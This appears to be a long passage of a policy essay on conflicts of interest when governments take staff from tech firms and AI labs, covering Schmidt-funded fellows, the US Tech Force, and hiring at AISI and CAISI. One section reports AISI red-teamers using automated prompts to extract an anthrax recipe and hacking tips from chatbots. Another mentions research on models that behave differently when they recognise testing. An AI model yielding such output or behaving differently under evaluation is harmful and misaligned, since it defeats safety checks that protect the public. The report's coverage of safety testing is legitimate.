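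At least one staff member followed the lawyers' advice. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the privacy group EPIC, notes that the lawyers urged this person to withdraw from a fellowship funded by Schmidt Futures. Two other officials kept working part-time for the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre that Lander used to lead and whose board Schmidt chaired.

A spokesperson for the science office replied that its lawyers review every newcomer for conflicts of interest and order recusals where necessary. The spokesperson added that the office had only $5 million a year and had to recruit experts quickly. E&E News' *Meet the climate and energy wonks in Biden's embattled science office* counts 140 staff, including those on other organisations' payrolls. The budget comes to about $36,000 for each of them, so the office could not have run at that size without borrowing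 people. Many came from other federal agencies, though, and were not funded by a billionaire. The office's defenders also told E&E that it had long used fellows with outside funding. That is a reason not to single out the Biden administration, but it doesn't make the practice safe.

Schmidt Futures said it was bringing talented people together to solve problems in science and society. By December 2022, Politico had traced Schmidt's money, through FAS, to the salaries of more than two dozen officials across the administration. A spokesperson for Schmidt responded that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" (The Washington Times, 2022). Schmidt was one of more than 20 backers of the Day One Project, so he was not the only source of the fellows' funding.

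But White House officials sometimes treated FAS and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. One conference programme listed a fellow at the Department of Education as a "Schmidt Impact Fellow". If staff think of a nonprofit's fellowship as Schmidt's, they may feel grateful to Schmidt for it, even if it has many other donors.

Section 208 does little about this. It treats the financial interests of FAS, the assignee's employer, as the assignee's own, but not those of Schmidt, who gave FAS the money. As long as an assignee owned no shares in Abacus.AI and wasn't seeking a job there, the statute would probably let them work on a policy that made Schmidt richer. The science office's lawyers therefore had to worry about influence in cases where they might not have been able to identify a crime.

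Grassley asked the office for a list of its IPA assignees and copies of their agreements. He also asked how it checked for conflicts of interest, and questioned why the Department of Energy had helped find money for a White House official. These requests were sensible because the agreements would show what each person was supposed to do and whether anyone had considered the donor's investments.

Neither Grassley nor Winters identifies a decision that a Schmidt-funded official changed in Schmidt's favour. Such a decision would be hard to isolate, because Schmidt had more direct ways to influence AI policy. He had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged Congress to spend much more on AI research and later boasted that its work had inspired hundreds of bills. A few friendly officials would have added little to that influence. The stronger objection is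 that the science office helped a donor with large AI investments pay people who worked on technology policy, and relied on lawyers to limit the damage.

Horizon's placements in federal agencies raise a similar problem with a different kind of donor. Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon fellows were working on AI at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. If they served as IPA assignees employed by Horizon, section 208 would cover Horizon's own financial interests. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation had funded Horizon, but section 208 would not cover his stake in Anthropic or the foundation's opinions about AI.

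### The US Tech Force

The IPA doesn't allow companies to lend staff to the government, and the US Tech Force avoids this restriction by putting them on the government's payroll. OPM launched the programme in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists to speed up the government's use of AI and work on its hardest technical problems. Most are early-career engineers on two-year terms who report to their agencies' leaders. OPM also planned to recruit more than 100 managers from partner companies, who could take leave from their jobs instead of resigning.

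OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said at the launch that about 25 companies had joined. They included OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Databricks, Coinbase and Robinhood, according to *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026), a complaint by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW). Microsoft, Palantir and the defence company Anduril are also partners, and Cisco, Scale AI and Cognition AI joined later. The companies offer training and mentors, and nominate employees for government posts.

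The programme's targets are easier to find than its results. In March 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that it was unclear how many people would come on leave. In August, CREW still cited the target of about 1,000 and gave no count of people in post.

In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026), the director makes the case for the programme. Fewer than 2 percent of American workers have federal jobs, and he thinks the government should be able to draw on the other 98 percent for a year or two at a time. Almost anyone the government would want from a technology company holds unvested shares. Making them give up the shares would be "unworkable", he writes, and restructuring the awards would be complicated. OPM therefore asked the Justice Department whether employees on leave could keep their restricted stock units (RSUs) without breaking section 209.

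### What the Justice Department decided

The department said yes, first orally in February and then in a written opinion on March 3, 2026. It considered a hypothetical Company A, a large, publicly traded technology business that has contracts with the agency its employee is joining. Company A granted the employee RSUs in December 2024, before anyone had discussed a government job. The RSUs vest every quarter for three years as long as the employee stays with the company, and time on leave counts.

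OPM conceded most of section 209 at the outset. The employee would be a federal official, the vesting shares would count as a contribution to salary, and they would come from outside the government. Only the link to government service remained in dispute. The department usually looks at six factors to decide whether there is one:

- whether the company does substantial business with the agency;
- whether the employee can influence the agency on the company's behalf;
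- whether the company says that it is paying for government service;
- whether the circumstances point to some other motive;
- whether people outside government get the same benefit;
- whether the company distributes it on a basis unrelated to government service.

The department saw little danger in the company having an ordinary contract with a large agency. It would worry more if the agency were small or if the contract supplied much of the company's revenue. OPM's description of the jobs reassured the department about influence. Tech Force members would hold posts at GS-14, a senior grade below the executive ranks, and would work on separate technology projects without making policy. They would also recuse themselves from anything affecting their company.

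A company passes the test of stated intent if it says that it is not paying for government service, or if it says nothing about its intent. The department admits that this is a low bar, since few companies would say that they were paying for government service.

The department therefore gave more weight to how the company treats other people on leave. If an employee who leaves to teach in a school also keeps her RSUs, the company probably isn't rewarding government work. The evidence for that is weaker if the company grants leave only for illness, new babies and federal jobs, because the law often requires medical and parental leave. The department still wouldn't treat that as decisive. It would also be concerned if the company gave better health insurance to employees on leave for government work than to those on comparable leave.

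The opinion's central argument is that the employee earned the RSUs before the government job came up. Company A fixed the number, schedule and conditions in December 2024, and the RSUs then simply vest as time passes. The department compared this with advice it gave in 1976 about White House Fellows, who spend a year in government. A company could count that year towards a fellow's seniority, and so towards longer holidays later, but it could not normally give the fellow several weeks' paid holiday for the fellowship year itself. The department considered RSUs more like seniority, though it conceded that the question was closer.

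That is a plausible reading of section 209, but the employee had not fully "earned" the shares in 2024, because she must remain employed by the company until each vesting date to receive them. The department itself says that companies use RSUs to keep staff. The shares she receives during her government service are therefore partly a reward for staying with the company. They may not be payment for government work, which is all that section 209 forbids, but they give her a continuing reason to care about the company. The opinion quotes a court's remark that RSUs "align the employees' financial incentives with those of the company".

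The department treated that incentive as a matter for section 208. At OPM's request, it assumed that Tech Force members would recuse themselves from every matter affecting their company. It also relied on recusal under section 209, when it found that employees would have little chance to influence an agency on their company's behalf. Part of the argument for letting them keep the shares therefore depends on recusal working in practice.

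The department's approval was limited. It approved the arrangement only "as a facial matter", meaning the design is lawful but a particular case might not be. It was wary of new share awards during government service and would not say how it would treat a discretionary award made shortly before or after a nomination. It advised OPM to make sure companies nominate people only after making any such awards. It didn't consider the elaborate pay packages of top executives, because OPM had described the typical recruit as young and relatively inexperienced.

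That description fits the early-career engineers better than the managers, and an OPM spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the opinion would mainly apply to the managers. Some managers may be in their twenties with standard contracts, but a company is more likely to make a special award to a manager it wants back than to a junior engineer.

Kupor notes that the opinion binds the executive branch, and he expects other exchange programmes to use it. The department wrote that its reasoning doesn't depend on the employer being a technology company or the employee joining the Tech Force.

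### How the rules work for one manager

The following example is invented. A manager takes two years' unpaid leave from a publicly traded AI company to lead a software team in a federal agency. She holds 1,000 unvested restricted stock units, and the company's shares trade at $400, so the units are worth $400,000. If the price moves by 2 percent, or $8 a share, she gains or loses $8,000.

If the units vest in eight equal quarterly instalments and the share price stays steady, she receives $50,000 in shares every quarter, or $200,000 a year, slightly more than the top ordinary federal salary in Washington. If she had to resign to join the government, she would lose shares worth more than two years of top federal pay, so Kupor is right that few people in her position would come. But if she keeps the units, her company will pay her more than the government does.

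Under section 209, she can probably keep them if the company granted them in the ordinary way before it nominated her and also lets employees who take leave for other reasons keep theirs. If it gave her 200 extra units as a farewell present on the day of her nomination, she could no longer rely on the opinion.

What she may work on depends on section 208 and its exemptions for small shareholdings. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised one of the limits from $5,000 to $15,000, where it remains. The limits apply to the combined holdings of an official, spouse and minor children:

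| Kind of matter | Limit for publicly traded shares | Limit for shares in a private company |
|---|---|---|
| A contract, investigation or similar matter in which the company is a party | $15,000 | No exemption |
| A similar matter that affects the company, though it is not a party | $25,000 | No exemption |
| A rule or standard that affects a class of companies | $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all those affected | No exemption |

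The agency wants an AI assistant for its staff, and her company and a rival both bid. She must stand aside from the decision. Her possible gain is $8,000, but the $15,000 limit applies to the value of her whole holding, which is almost 27 times the limit. She would have to stand aside even without RSUs, because she is still the company's employee and its interests count as hers under section 208. The exemptions cover only interests that come from owning securities.

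A colleague who had resigned from the same company and kept $12,000 of its ordinary shares would be under the limit. Section 208 would let him help choose the winner, although a separate federal rule on impartiality might disqualify him if he had left the company within the past year.

The agency is drafting a security standard that developers of frontier models must meet before it will buy from them. Only a few companies make such models, so the standard is probably a particular matter. If compliance would be expensive, or if her company already meets the standard and its rivals don't, the standard would affect the company fairly directly. She should recuse herself, because $400,000 is far above the $25,000 limit and she is still the company's employee.

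The answer is less clear for a voluntary standard on how any organisation should keep records of its software. The standard would cover thousands of businesses, and her company might ignore it, so Section 208 may let her take part. OPM's promise to recuse people from "any matter affecting" their company sounds stricter than the statute, but its effect will depend on how broadly OPM interprets "affecting".

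If her team is repairing a benefits system that uses none of her company's products, and no new contract is at stake, she can do the work. If the team later needs a cloud provider and her company sells cloud services, she must leave that decision to someone else. She also must not write the technical requirements in a way that favours her company, because section 208 covers substantial work on a decision as well as the final choice.

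Shares in a private lab such as OpenAI would restrict her more, because the small-holding exemptions cover only publicly traded securities. Even $1,000 of private shares could keep her out of a matter that affected the lab. She could ask her agency for an individual waiver, which it can grant if it decides the interest is too small to affect her work. Private shares are also harder to sell, because they have no open market and an employee may have to wait until the company arranges a sale.

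Private shares also weaken the section 209 argument. The Justice Department declined to consider start-ups because it understood that they may use RSUs to save on salaries. If a company substitutes shares for salary, RSUs that vest during government service look more like current wages than a reward for earlier work. OpenAI is much larger than a typical start-up, so the department might accept its RSUs on the same terms, but the department assumed a publicly traded company in its opinion.

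### Will recusal work?

OPM has promised that participants will recuse themselves from matters affecting their home company and hold technical posts without policymaking duties, and that companies will expressly confirm they do not intend to pay for government service. Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, doubts recusal will be enough. One of the programme's purposes is to put AI into government, and he told Nextgov/FCW that officials advising on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his day. He didn't want an ethics lawyer to have to "babysit" them.

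Painter's objection is strongest when a company's products are widely used in government. An employee of a small robotics firm could work on tax software for two years without affecting the firm at all, but a manager on leave from Microsoft who worked on government computers for that long would struggle to avoid decisions that affect Microsoft. She might recuse herself from the obvious contracts and still recommend a file format or security setting that made it harder for the agency to switch to a competitor.

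A GS-14 manager's rank offers only limited protection, because even if she has no power to sign a contract, her superiors may rely on her to tell them which product works. Congressional fellows are in a similar position when they choose which options a senator sees.

Cynthia Brown, CREW's senior ethics counsel, suggested a simpler rule to Nextgov/FCW: if the government thinks people from industry are better suited to the work, "let them leave their job". She also asked why the government was replacing the technologists it had just pushed out with people who might still be beholden to another employer. Under her rule, recruits would have no unvested shares or guaranteed job to return to, but most candidates would decline if Kupor is right about what they would lose.

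As a middle course, a Tech Force partner might let a manager's RSUs vest early, so that she could resign, sell the shares and still apply for a job there later. According to the Justice Department's opinion, the department approved an agreement in 2002 in which a company gave a federal employee stock ahead of schedule, because the company had made similar agreements with other former employees. Many partners would probably refuse, since they would be paying someone who had no duty to come back. The law would also still require them to avoid rewarding her for entering government. But an agency that wanted a manager to work on AI procurement would get far more use out of her if she had resigned and sold her shares.

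CREW is also concerned about participants who move on to company jobs. It wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear what safeguards the Tech Force had put in place for them. The programme treats such moves as a benefit of joining, so OPM must have expected them.

### The complaint against Scott Kupor

CREW's complaint was about the director's own shares in one of the partner companies. In a December 2025 interview, Kupor had named Robinhood, a share-trading app, as a partner. In June 2026 he reported selling Robinhood stock worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. On August 21, CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate whether he had broken section 208 or the impartiality rules, and whether he or other officials held shares in any of the other partners.

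An OPM spokesperson had already told NOTUS, which reported the holding in July, that the ethics review at Kupor's confirmation did not require him to sell, because "OPM has no financial relationship with [the] company". The ethics agreement Kupor signed in April 2025 did not mention selling his Robinhood holding either, but in it he recognised his duty to stand aside from matters in which he kept a financial interest.

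OPM's answer is incomplete. Section 208 applies when an official's work affects the value of a holding, whether or not the agency pays the company. The review took place before the Tech Force existed, so it could not have covered Robinhood's part in the programme. Kupor's stake was more than 100 times the $15,000 limit, so the small-holding exemption would not apply.

This still doesn't mean that he broke the law. CREW would need to show that he took a substantial part in choosing or promoting Robinhood as a partner, and that the partnership had a direct and predictable effect on the company's finances. His praise for Robinhood in an interview is evidence that he was involved, but not of how OPM chose the company. Robinhood gets publicity and a chance to recruit people with government experience, which may be worth very little to a company of its size. The statute sets no minimum gain, but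 a speculative benefit doesn't count. The impartiality rules are easier to apply, because they cover situations in which a reasonable person would question an official's motives, even if no gain can be proved.

CREW's request is an allegation, and the inspector general would have to establish the facts. If Kupor chose Robinhood, he broke the rule his own programme depends on. OPM asked the Justice Department to assume that more than 100 managers would reliably recuse themselves from matters involving their companies, and this will be harder to enforce if the director didn't recuse himself.

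### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They would advise the Army part-time and keep their civilian jobs.

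Section 209 lets employers keep paying reservists called to active duty under certain laws, and its exception for special government employees can cover reserve officers on active duty for training. Section 208 has no such exception. The Army said that it would keep the executives off projects that could bring them or their companies financial gain, and would bar them from sharing information with their employers. The second restriction goes beyond the recusal OPM described to the Justice Department. These commitments are demanding for Sankar, whose company's main business includes selling software to the Army.

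## Recruits and secondees from AI labs in government AI institutes

The Army's technology executives advise a customer of their industry. Lab recruits at a government AI institute can be involved more directly with a former employer, because they may test a model it is about to release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test unreleased models, and both need the labs' consent to access them.

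### What happens to a lab's model

Testing starts with an agreement that lets the institute use a model before the public can. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, oversaw such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal (2025). When the Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, it kept voluntary agreements with developers among the institute's tasks, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports. The AI Security Institute also works with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* it credits both companies with sharing non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Knowing how a safeguard works helps a tester beat it, but it would also help a competitor copy it, so a tester who hopes for a job at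 a rival lab has information that the rival would want.

The testers then decide what to try and how much effort to spend on it. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and got hacking tips from it. If the team had stopped after three hours, it could have truthfully reported that the safeguards held. A tester who is fond of a lab can therefore help it without falsifying anything, by stopping early or choosing attacks the lab has already prepared for, while one with a grudge can spend longer on that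 lab's model than on any other.

The results also need interpretation. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company's network, which has 32 steps and would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. If a model completes 20 steps and then gets stuck, one tester may reasonably conclude that it can't carry out the attack, and another that a moderately skilled criminal could finish it. A tester who used to work at the lab that built the model, and remembers how hard the lab worked on safety, may lean towards the first conclusion without noticing.

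Next, the institute tells the lab privately what it found. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said companies "try to fix it, report something back to us". Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many of the weaknesses AISI found before releasing their models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This may be the most useful thing AISI does for public safety, but outsiders can't see how hard the testers pushed for a fix or what they let pass.

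The wording of government researchers' assessments matters because the labs quote it. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models out of concern about their hacking abilities, then lifted the controls after about two weeks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that Anthropic said at the time that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is Anthropic's account, and the researchers may have put it more cautiously. If one of them had recently worked at Anthropic, rivals would have had reason to distrust the praise.

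The last decision is whether and when to publish. AISI released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. If AISI had waited two months, other governments would have been working out how to respond without an official check on Anthropic's own description of Mythos. AISI keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain government agencies and companies. In another answer on Parallel Parliament, from January 2026, Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which models AISI tests. If AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders often can't tell whether it found nothing, held back a report or never had access.

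### Who works at AISI

AISI has had close links with the labs from the start. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. The government presents its recruitment from these companies as a strength. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, told Parliament in July 2025 that AISI drew its technical talent from the world's best labs, and named the same three companies.

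Several leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) have worked at AI labs. According to its *About* page, its chief technology officer came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Turnover is high. By November, AISI's *Careers* page described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist, and the institute had two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. The website also mentions more than 100 technical staff with experience in "industry, academic and nonprofit labs", a description too broad to show how many worked for frontier labs.

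The government exempted AISI from civil service pay limits so it could hire these people, but staff below its senior leaders still earn at most £145,000. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies to join, and some describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty". Any remaining commercial interest comes from investments, which is why Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining.

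### Jade Leung's two jobs

Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined AISI. By May 2026 she was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She therefore helped to run the body that tests OpenAI's models and could also advise the prime minister on what to do about the results.

Her past at OpenAI is the obvious objection, but holding both jobs would be a problem for anyone. An adviser who thinks a test is inconclusive can normally tell the prime minister so. If she also helps lead the institute that ran the test, he may mistake her view and the institute's for two independent opinions. On the other hand, he quickly gets advice from someone who knows what the tests can and can't measure. AISI's careers page advertises the chance to work with the prime minister's AI adviser.

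Jade Leung's link to OpenAI would matter much more if she still owned shares in the company. AISI's short biography of her mentions her old job but not her investments. In September 2026, two months after Andy Burnham became prime minister, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced two new posts for her, as vice-chair of the institute and as security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce.

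### What if a lab says no?

AISI has no regulatory power, so a lab can refuse to let it test a model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. Less than three months later, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office, quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, neither confirmed nor denied this, but said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

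Whatever Anthropic's reason, the report points to a pressure on AISI that is unrelated to its staff's careers. A lab that dislikes one evaluation can withhold the next model. A former GCHQ officer with no technology shares has as much reason to worry about that as a former OpenAI researcher. A ban on hiring from the labs would not remove this pressure, and could make it worse if the labs trust former colleagues with more access than they would give strangers.

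Voluntary access also limits what the testers know. AISI claims "privileged access" to the companies' development approaches, but The Star reports that the institute's researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained and created. Both may be true if the labs share only selected details. A recruit who has trained such models can fill some of the gaps from experience, although a confidentiality agreement may limit what they can tell colleagues.

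Parliament could ask AISI how it handles this, but MPs have had trouble arranging a meeting. The Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Almost two months later, the committee complained that it had only just received an answer. AISI had proposed a date when MPs would be away. This may have been just poor administration, as the government was also breaking up AISI's parent department. But AISI keeps much of its work secret, so it needs to be available to the people who can question it.

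The European Commission's AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and seek fines if a company refuses access. It also needed technical staff quickly, and in 2024 it advertised for technology specialists on fixed-term contracts. A scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies, advises it. An AI Office evaluator who used to work at a lab may still be lenient with that lab, but has less reason to do so to keep it cooperating.

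### Secondees and Meta's fellowship

A current lab employee on loan to AISI would be a much more serious problem than a former employee working there. The current employee would test their own employer's models or learn its rivals' secrets, and then return to the lab.

There is no clear evidence that AISI has ever had a secondee from an AI lab. Its careers page lists secondments as a working arrangement but doesn't give the secondees' employers. In a limited search of parliamentary answers, no minister named a serving lab employee at AISI. This is only weak evidence that there are none, since a staff register or freedom of information response could show a secondment that no minister has mentioned. AISI could settle the question by publishing its secondees' home employers, even without naming the secondees.

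Transformer reports that the technology department did have fellowships to encourage people in industry to spend a year on secondment in the public sector more generally. In July 2026 the Burnham government decided to replace the department with a new one for business, innovation, science and trade, according to Computer Weekly. The future of these schemes depends on the new department. British ministries have also long borrowed staff from accounting firms. A secondee who builds software for a ministry raises the same concern as a Tech Force manager, because they may steer the ministry towards their employer's products.

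In 2025 Meta gave $1 million to the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, for an Open-Source AI Fellowship that places AI experts in government for a year to build open-source tools. Another organisation runs the programme and the fellows have no Meta job to return to, so they aren't Meta secondees. In that respect they resemble the AAAS fellows in the US Senate, although a single company backed this programme.

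Meta had a commercial interest in the programme's subject, because it had spent years promoting its own openly available models and gains if governments get used to building on such models. It did not need to influence any individual fellow, because the fellowship was already committed to open-source work, as its name indicates. The conflict is still milder than it would be at AISI, because the fellows build tools rather than evaluate Meta's models, and other engineers can inspect open-source code for signs that it favours one supplier. The conflict would become more serious if a fellow advised ministers on whether to restrict open models.

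### Paul Christiano and the NIST staff

The best-known American dispute over a lab recruit concerned Paul Christiano and began with objections to his opinions. Christiano helped pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and led a team at OpenAI that tried to make language models behave as intended. He left to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, where he started a project to test the labs' frontier models from outside. In early 2024 the Commerce Department was preparing to appoint him to CAISI, the NIST body then called the US AI Safety Institute.

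That March, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over Christiano's appointment. It cited at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" but didn't say whether they worked at NIST. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly ordered the appointment herself, and one source alleged that Christiano had been rushed through the hiring process. The staff reportedly feared for the institute's objectivity because of his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future of humanity should take priority. VentureBeat mentioned no objection to his years at OpenAI.

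Raimondo went ahead with Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety in April. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models for abilities that could threaten national security, according to Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which quotes a report by Ars Technica. His critics pointed to a podcast in which he had said the chance of "doom" might approach 50 percent soon after AI systems reached human level.

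A scientist who expects disaster may be too quick to see a dangerous ability in an ambiguous result. People usually fear the opposite bias in a lab recruit. Publishing the tests in enough detail for sceptical colleagues to repeat them helps guard against both. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers that President Biden had given the institute. He also sympathised with NIST's scientists, who were used to measuring things that already exist and now had to evaluate hypothetical risks. He thought Raimondo should reconsider if appointing Christiano would make the agency's best people leave.

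In July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised an objection that VentureBeat's sources had not. In a letter to the National Science Foundation about its AI staff, he complained that some of the officials carrying out Biden's AI order were "closely tied to the companies that already dominate the industry" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). A footnote gives two examples, Christiano and Tantum Collins, a National Security Council staffer who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. The footnote cites their past jobs as evidence of close ties. Cruz did not claim that either man still owned shares in his old company or had done it a favour.

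Cruz's concern about information was more convincing. He noted that such officials might receive AI companies' "sensitive proprietary data". A former Google DeepMind employee who sees a rival's secrets creates a risk even if he is no longer loyal to Google, though a firewall can reduce it. Cruz was less careful about money. He cited placements that Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz had funded, and concluded that "large AI technology companies" were shaping federal policy from the inside. But Schmidt no longer ran Google and Moskovitz's money came from his philanthropy, so neither example involved an AI company paying an official.

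### Collin Burns and Anthropic

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to direct CAISI. It replaced him within days, apparently because of a past job at an AI lab.

Accounts differ on what happened to Burns. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still being onboarded when the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term. A Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal, which published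 Mitchell's story, removed an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI, so he may never have formally started.

Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the Post's account mentions only Anthropic. If that account is right, the White House was keeping out someone who had worked for a company it was in dispute with, rather than applying a general rule against lab recruits. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the time, so the government apparently trusted Anthropic's product more than it trusted a former Anthropic employee.

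Caution was reasonable, because federal impartiality rules might have kept Burns out of matters involving Anthropic until a year after he left the company. A junior tester under the same restriction can hand the model to a colleague, but a director would have to leave some of CAISI's most important decisions to a deputy. The department should have known this when it chose him, because his time at Anthropic was publicly known. It could have appointed him on condition that he sold any Anthropic shares and let someone else handle the company's models. Neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk mentions such an offer.

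Past employment alone is a poor reason to exclude someone. Recruits can sell their shares and stand aside from cases, but they can't change where they used to work. A past job also doesn't show which way someone is biased. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. A rule that excluded everyone who had worked at Anthropic would treat him the same as a colleague who left on good terms and hoped to return. To judge the risk, an institute would need to know when the person left, what they still own, whether they want to go back and which models they would test.

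Fall, who replaced Burns at CAISI, resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent head in November.

### Pressure from the White House

CAISI's staff may now have more to fear from the White House than from the labs. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October 2026 The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber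 director. Six months earlier, around the time Burns lost the directorship, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

The Associated Press gave a similar account the following month. In its report, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two unnamed former officials say that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to the AP's specific questions about the centre.

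By then the centre had stopped publishing its research. In the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, June 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked Kratsios and Cairncross about reports that CAISI had orders to stop releasing its test results. Earlier that month, President Trump had ordered a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He pointed out that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had helped researchers and businesses avoid insecure models.

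Secrecy is reasonable for a test that shows exactly how to break into a power station, but harder to justify for every finding about every model. It also makes conflicts of interest harder to detect. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders can't check what its researchers thought of Anthropic's "extraordinarily strong" safeguards, or whether they treated one lab more gently than another.

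Ethics rules for lab recruits would not stop the White House from suppressing a damning report, even one written by a career scientist with no shares or friends in the industry. Staff also know that the administration can end their careers. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to fire as many as 500 NIST employees who were still on probation, which typically lasts for a federal worker's first year. The AI institute was little more than a year old, so its recent recruits were especially at risk.

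The labs could benefit from political control even if they had not asked for it. Some critics told the Associated Press that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs money, since the agency puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget and less than the think tank IFP's estimate of $15 million. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support. A company might make that request because it believes in independent testing or because a government test reassures its customers.

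### Should the institutes hire from the labs?

The best argument for hiring people from AI labs is that very few others have built a frontier model. Lab recruits know which claims in a company's safety report are routine and which would be remarkable if true. They may also recognise when a lab has tested its model under conditions that make it look safer than it is. A government that refused to hire them would have to rely more on what the labs chose to tell it.

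Not every job at these institutes needs lab experience, however. Davies joined AISI after Harvard, turning down a technology job in San Francisco, and his red team got past OpenAI's safeguards in an afternoon. Such attacks take ingenuity and persistence, which institutes can find in recruits from universities and intelligence agencies. Lab experience probably helps more with questions that depend on how a model was trained. For example, AISI studies whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, and people who have trained such models are likely to have better ideas about where to look for this.

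AISI's record offers some reassurance about its recruits' independence. AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including those of Anthropic and Google, two of the companies it hires from. This suggests that its staff are not protecting their old employers by declaring their models safe. But it doesn't show how many gaps a team without lab ties would have found, or how serious it would have judged them.

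The institute's public warnings are also unwelcome to the labs in some respects, since a company that wants to sell much more capable AI systems is unlikely to want the government to question whether they can be made safe. On November 30, 2026, AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). The letter said that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for such systems. Burnham quoted its conclusions to a parliamentary committee the same day, according to The Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

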